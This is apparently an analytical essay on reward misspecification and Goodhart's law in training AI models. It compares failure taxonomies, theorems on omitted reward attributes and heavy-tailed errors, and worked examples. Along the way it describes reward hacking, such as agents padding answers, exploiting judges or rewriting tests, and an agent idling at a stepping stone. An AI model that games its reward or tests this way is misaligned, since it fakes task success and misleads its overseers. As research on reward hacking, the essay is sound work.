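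A criterion with a sensible weight can also reward the wrong thing because of its wording. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a medical rubric that requires the model to ask where the patient lives. A judge gave credit to a response that only said guidelines differ by region. If the criterion says "considers the patient's location", such responses will earn credit at any weight. The problem was common. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from responses that had earned credit, two judges still gave credit 82% and 70% of the time.

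Fan and Yoon's method rewords criteria and adjusts their weights during training. Removing both steps lowered the score by 3.17 points on one medical benchmark and 4.40 on another. Rewording mattered more on the first benchmark and reweighting on the second, but they ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A new model trained from the start on the final rubric, with all its improvements, scored 9.04 on the first benchmark, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. The model whose rubric changed during training scored 13.02, and ordinary training on the original rubric reached 10.56. The rubric changes seem to have helped because they addressed the errors the model was making at the time, so the best criteria and weights may depend on how far training has progressed.

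## Whether the distinction predicts how optimization fails

A designer who knows that a proxy is faulty may still want to know how it will fail. The agent might behave slightly worse than optimally, or it might do something nobody expected. If misweighted rewards tended to fail in one way and wrong-feature rewards in another, knowing which kind the proxy was would help the designer predict the failure, even though the classification depends on how features are listed.

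### Four ways a proxy can fail

According to a well-known version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide such failures into four mechanisms:

- Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better players, but the tallest person available is probably not the best.
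- Extremal failure happens when optimization leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.
- Causal failure happens when someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the scores, but the students learn nothing.
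- Adversarial failure happens when another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Regressional failure is usually the mildest. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the goal is on average half as far above its mean as the proxy is. Choosing the highest proxy score is still worthwhile, but the expected gain is half what it appears to be. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of failure.

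### Why relabelling can't change the mechanism

One might expect each label to correspond to one of these mechanisms. A misweighted proxy counts the right things, so on this view it would work until an optimizer pushed one of them to an extreme. A wrong-feature proxy measures something that merely accompanies the goal, so it would fail causally, with the agent producing the measurement but not the goal.

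The claim that the distinction predicts how optimization fails can't hold for every feature list. If an optimizer receives only total scores, it will behave the same way however engineers write the reward, as long as the reward function, environment and starting policy stay the same. If training involves chance, each outcome will have the same probability. The only exceptions are learning methods that use the feature list itself. But engineers can change the label of almost any faulty proxy by listing its features differently, so the same failure can come with either label.

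*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that gives one of three answers to a question. The true reward is q, and the proxy is 0.6q + 0.4s, where s is a spurious score.

| Answer | Probability | q | s | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.88. But the proxy is highest for C, which is rare and the worst of the three. This is an extremal failure. With q and s as the features, the proxy has a wrong-feature error because it includes s.

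Now let u = q + s and v = q − s. The true reward is 0.5u + 0.5v and the proxy is 0.5u + 0.1v, so the error is a misweighting that gives v too little weight. The optimizer still picks C.

The failure does depend on how hard the optimizer pushes. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The average true reward in this example then changes as follows:

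| Answers generated | Chance of ending up with C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

The labels could still be associated with different failure mechanisms if the list of features were fixed. For example, a team that always used the same list might find that its misweighted rewards usually failed at extremes. The nine published examples are too few to show such a pattern, and a team with a different list couldn't assume that the pattern held for its own labels.

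### Whether the mechanisms depend on description

The mechanisms have a similar problem, since the same failure can fall under more than one of them. Whether a failure is extremal depends on which situations count as ordinary. A developer who reads 20 of the model's answers has about a two-thirds chance of never seeing C, and if so will think that optimization produced a new kind of answer. A developer who reads 10,000 answers will see C about 200 times and recognize it as a familiar answer that the proxy overrates, so the failure looks regressional. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, which also depends on where the data lie.

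The type of failure also depends on the designer's assumptions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a metric that partly depends on a factor the designer has ignored. If that factor's effect resembles the random error the designer expected, the result is a worse regressional failure; otherwise, the failure is extremal.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the same mistake can lead to regressional or extremal failure when someone selects among existing cases, and to causal failure when someone intervenes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) mentions answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. If a developer uses length as the proxy and picks the longest of several answers that people have already written, it will probably be one of the more informative ones. If the developer instead trains a model to write longer answers, the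 model can pad them. However, the paper treats causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and predicts that the two will look similar in its own experiments.

Some subtypes even depend on which variables are listed. Suppose a teacher secretly corrects the students' exam papers before grading. If a causal diagram includes learning, written answers and scores, the teacher has intervened on an intermediate step. If it includes only learning and scores, the teacher has manipulated the metric directly. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as different kinds of causal failure.

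Adversarial failure overlaps with all the others, because an adversary can cause any of them. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category seems too broad to be very useful. Its author also tentatively objected that adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, while regressional and extremal failure are defined statistically, but has since more or less accepted this difference.

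So the mechanisms depend on what the designers have observed and assumed and on what the optimizer can do, not on which features the designers use to write the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes another classification that doesn't depend on those features, sorting failures by what the agent exploits: superficial traits (such as length), shortcuts in reasoning, the judge, or the tests and tools around the task. For example, an agent that can't edit its tests can't cheat by rewriting them, whatever features the reward uses.

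### What happens to omitted attributes

A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is the best evidence that the label can predict something. They prove that an agent drives the attributes that its proxy omits to their lowest possible values, under these conditions:

- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- Raising any attribute uses up more of some limited resource.
- Raising any attribute raises the true utility, and raising any attribute in the proxy raises the proxy.
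- Optimization brings the world to a final state.

To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute is above its floor in the final state. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the agent can't have finished optimizing.

In their recommender example, utility is the sum of revenue M, engagement quality Q, diversity V and well-being W, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. If each attribute has a floor of 0, utility is highest when all four are 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes M + Q raises M and Q to about 7.07 and lowers V and W to 0, for a utility of 14.1.

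The theorem correctly predicts where V and W end up, but not how harmful the proxy is compared with a misweighted one. The same calculation for other proxies gives these results:

| Proxy | Error on this list | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2M + 2Q + V + W | Wrong weights | 19.0 |
| M + Q + V | Omits W | 17.3 |
| 100M + 100Q + V + W | Wrong weights | 14.3 |
| M + Q | Omits V and W | 14.1 |
| 10M + Q + V + W | Wrong weight | 12.8 |

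Giving revenue ten times its proper weight does more harm than leaving out both diversity and well-being. Giving diversity and well-being a hundredth of the weight of the other attributes is almost as bad as leaving them out.

Omission can even help at first. Suppose M and Q start at 1 while V and W start at 7, for a utility of 16. If the agent shifts resources evenly from V and W to M and Q, utility rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls towards 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of the limited resource. At the start, M and Q are seven times as sensitive as V and W. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the agent doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true utility. Designers could therefore benefit from an incomplete proxy by changing it as the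 sensitivities change.

A second theorem, about severe harm, assumes that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any level of utility, however low, optimization ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the recommender example, the floors at 0 limit the damage.

These predictions also depend on the list of attributes. Suppose we replace M with the sum S = M + Q + V + W and keep Q, V and W. A proxy that contains only S omits the other three attributes, but maximizing it gives the best possible utility of 20. The omitted attributes each end at 5, well above their floors.

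The proof fails for this list because lowering an omitted attribute no longer frees any resources. If S stays at 20 and Q falls from 5 to 4, M has to rise from 5 to 6. The squares of M and Q then total 52 instead of 50, so the change is impossible. Raising Q also doesn't increase utility when S stays fixed. The new list therefore violates the requirement that utility and resource use both rise with every attribute.

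The floors restrict the list further. On the original list, Q has a floor of 0. If an engineer lists M and M + Q instead, that floor becomes a requirement that M + Q be at least as large as M, which isn't a floor on either attribute alone. The only recodings that turn the original floors into separate floors for the new attributes are changes of units and order.

The theorem therefore gives the label predictive value when separate goods compete for a limited resource and each can decline independently. If designers know that diversity and well-being are like this, "the proxy leaves out diversity" is a useful warning. They know this from studying the environment, because the reward functions alone don't contain it.

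### Dimensions of quality that nobody evaluates

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting an older result from economics, that workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employers can measure. They assume that an AI system's output has N dimensions of quality and that its evaluation covers only K of them. The system has limited effort to spend, with diminishing returns on each dimension. It acts as if dimension i had the weight

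λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the dimension's true weight, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. For dimensions that nobody evaluates, only (1 − λ)wᵢ remains. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into these dimensions, as long as every dimension gets some effort.

For example, suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. If the evaluation gives accuracy a weight of 1 and omits clarity, the system spends 20% of its effort on clarity instead of 50%. Giving clarity a weight of 0.01 raises that share only to 20.3%.

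Wang and Huang divide each dimension's effective weight by its true weight to get a "distortion index", which developers could estimate before they release a system. When returns are the same on every dimension, the unevaluated dimensions have the lowest index and are neglected the most. An evaluated dimension with an index above 1 can also get too little effort, although Wang and Huang state that it gets too much. Suppose three equally important dimensions have indices of 2, 1.1 and 0.5. With square-root returns, they get 73%, 22% and 5% of the effort, although each should get a third. The dimension with an index of 1.1 gets too little because another has a much higher index.

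Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but they argue that their results hold for any division with K less than N. This is true only if the division also meets their other assumptions. For example, an analyst could list the true objective as one dimension among many. If the evaluation measured only that dimension, K would be 1 and N could be large, yet optimizing for the evaluation would not misdirect the system's effort. Their assumptions exclude this list because they require every dimension to have its own effort and its own positive weight.

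The same problem affects their reply to the suggestion that a single reward model could judge everything at once. They argue that a single score covers only one dimension, however complicated the model is, but one dimension is enough if that score equals the true objective.

They also argue that tools make reward hacking worse. Ten tools add at least ten dimensions, plus up to 45 for interactions between pairs of tools. If evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. Developers have good reason to worry about untested interactions, but the size of that share depends on how one counts dimensions.

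### Errors that help

Some predictions don't require a list of reward features. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use the agent's starting behaviour and learning method to predict the effect of a wrong score. They study policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method for training language models. It makes an output more likely when its reward is above the current average.

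In the simplest case, the model can adjust each output separately. Each output has a number called a logit, and outputs with higher logits are more likely. If an output has probability p and reward r, and the average reward is V, its logit grows at the rate p(r − V). The logit of a likely output can therefore grow faster than that of a better but less likely one.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. The model starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1:

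| Reward used in training | Growth rate for the best answer | Growth rate for the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| Proxy | 0.020 | −0.004 |

Training on the true reward moves the model towards the mediocre answer, where it can get stuck, while training on the proxy moves it towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the proxy. If the features are the individual answers, one of the proxy's weights is wrong by 1.8, and this large misweighting helps.

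Errors can also be harmless. A wrong score usually has little effect if it is below the starting average, unless it belongs to the best output. It also usually has little effect if the output is very unlikely at the start, but only for a limited training time. The longer training lasts, the less likely the output must be at the start for the error to remain harmless.

This explains how the earlier three-answer proxy could be safe with one optimizer and dangerous with another. C has the highest proxy score, but A's logit initially grows about 19 times as fast as C's because A is much more common. Policy gradient would therefore move first towards A, the best answer, while best-of-100 sampling would usually choose C.

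The most familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a very high proxy score. A moderately high score can also do harm by making the model stall at a bad output it already produces often. Shang and colleagues tested a related prediction by training a small language model to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. In such cases, rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

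They also used their theory to judge reward models before training. The usual test measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. Their version ignores mistakes that are probably harmless according to the theory. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure generally predicted improvement in the true reward better than the usual one. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The theory explains why some errors matter more than others, but it doesn't yet predict the results of training well.

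The feature lists that Shang and colleagues use describe the policy, and they determine how learning one answer changes the probability of another. Changing these lists can change what the agent learns, but recoding the reward's features cannot.

### Errors with heavy tails

Another way to predict how optimization fails is to look at the distribution of the proxy's errors. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors affect language models trained on human preferences. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

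Suppose developers start with a model whose proxy rewards exceed a threshold t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail). A new model can raise its average proxy reward by about 10 or more by producing outputs above the threshold with probability 10/t. The KL divergence is then:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
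| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

If the error is heavy-tailed, the same gain in proxy reward takes less KL divergence as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. If the true reward is light-tailed, it stays close to the original model's level under these policies, a failure they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of a true reward that is light-tailed and unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

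The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They warn that future rewards could still have heavy-tailed errors, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of the true reward.

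*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from such results that the outcome depends mainly on the relative thickness of the tails.

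That conclusion leaves out how the error and the goal are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the optimizer selects for higher proxy scores, even though the correlation between goal and proxy among the selected cases falls to 0. With a goal variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the goal rises by about 0.8 per unit of proxy if goal and error are independent, 0.71 if their covariance is 1, and 1.0 if it is −1.

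Their other example has a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, with large errors occurring mostly when the goal is low. Optimization then drives the goal towards its minimum of 0. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. When the proxy exceeds a large value m, the average goal is roughly 1/m² for one error tail and roughly 1/m³ for a thinner one. So a designer can't tell from the tails alone how quickly optimization will lower the goal.

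How optimization fails also depends on the optimizer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones. Its expected reward can grow only about as fast as a power of log n, so it can't exploit extreme scores with as little divergence from the original model as the policies that Kwa and colleagues describe. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that how hard to optimize should depend on how often the original model produces outputs with near-maximum proxy scores.

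Two engineers who compare the same scores under the same reference policy will find the same tails, whatever features they use.

### A small reward for a means to an end

It is natural to expect a small error in the weights to do little harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* tests this with the stepping-stone example, in which the agent has to pass through an unpleasant state to reach a valuable goal. People may reward the stepping stone because it leads to the goal. The paper models this by mixing the true reward r with the value V of each state, which measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there on:

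proxy = (1 − β)r + βV

β measures how much the proxy rewards means as if they were ends. The paper proves that for any fixed β above 0, however small, an agent that maximizes the proxy gets the worst possible average true reward if the goal is valuable enough and available rarely enough.

For example, suppose the goal is worth 1,000, the stepping stone is worth −1, and the agent has to wait an average of 1,000 steps in the common state before each attempt. If β is 1%, staying on the stepping stone earns a proxy reward of about 9 per step, while repeatedly going to the goal earns about 1, so the agent stays. Its average true reward is then −1 per step instead of almost 1. The same happens for any β above about 0.2%.

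Below that threshold, the error does no harm. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if one policy is uniquely best, a small enough error doesn't change that. But the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 0, and it depends on how the agent can move between states. The paper identifies two warning signs: states with high rewards that the agent can't visit often, and states with low rewards but high value that it can visit as often as it likes.

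Labeling the error a misweighting or a wrong feature doesn't help to detect this danger, because the label depends on how the features are listed. If the features are r and V, the proxy has an extra feature, but if there is one feature per state, it has the right features with slightly wrong weights. The failure looks causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the agent occupies the stepping stone without going on to the goal. Matching wrong features to causal failure therefore works for the first list but not for the second.

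The paper describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Its learned reward gave it points for getting close to the key, so it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.
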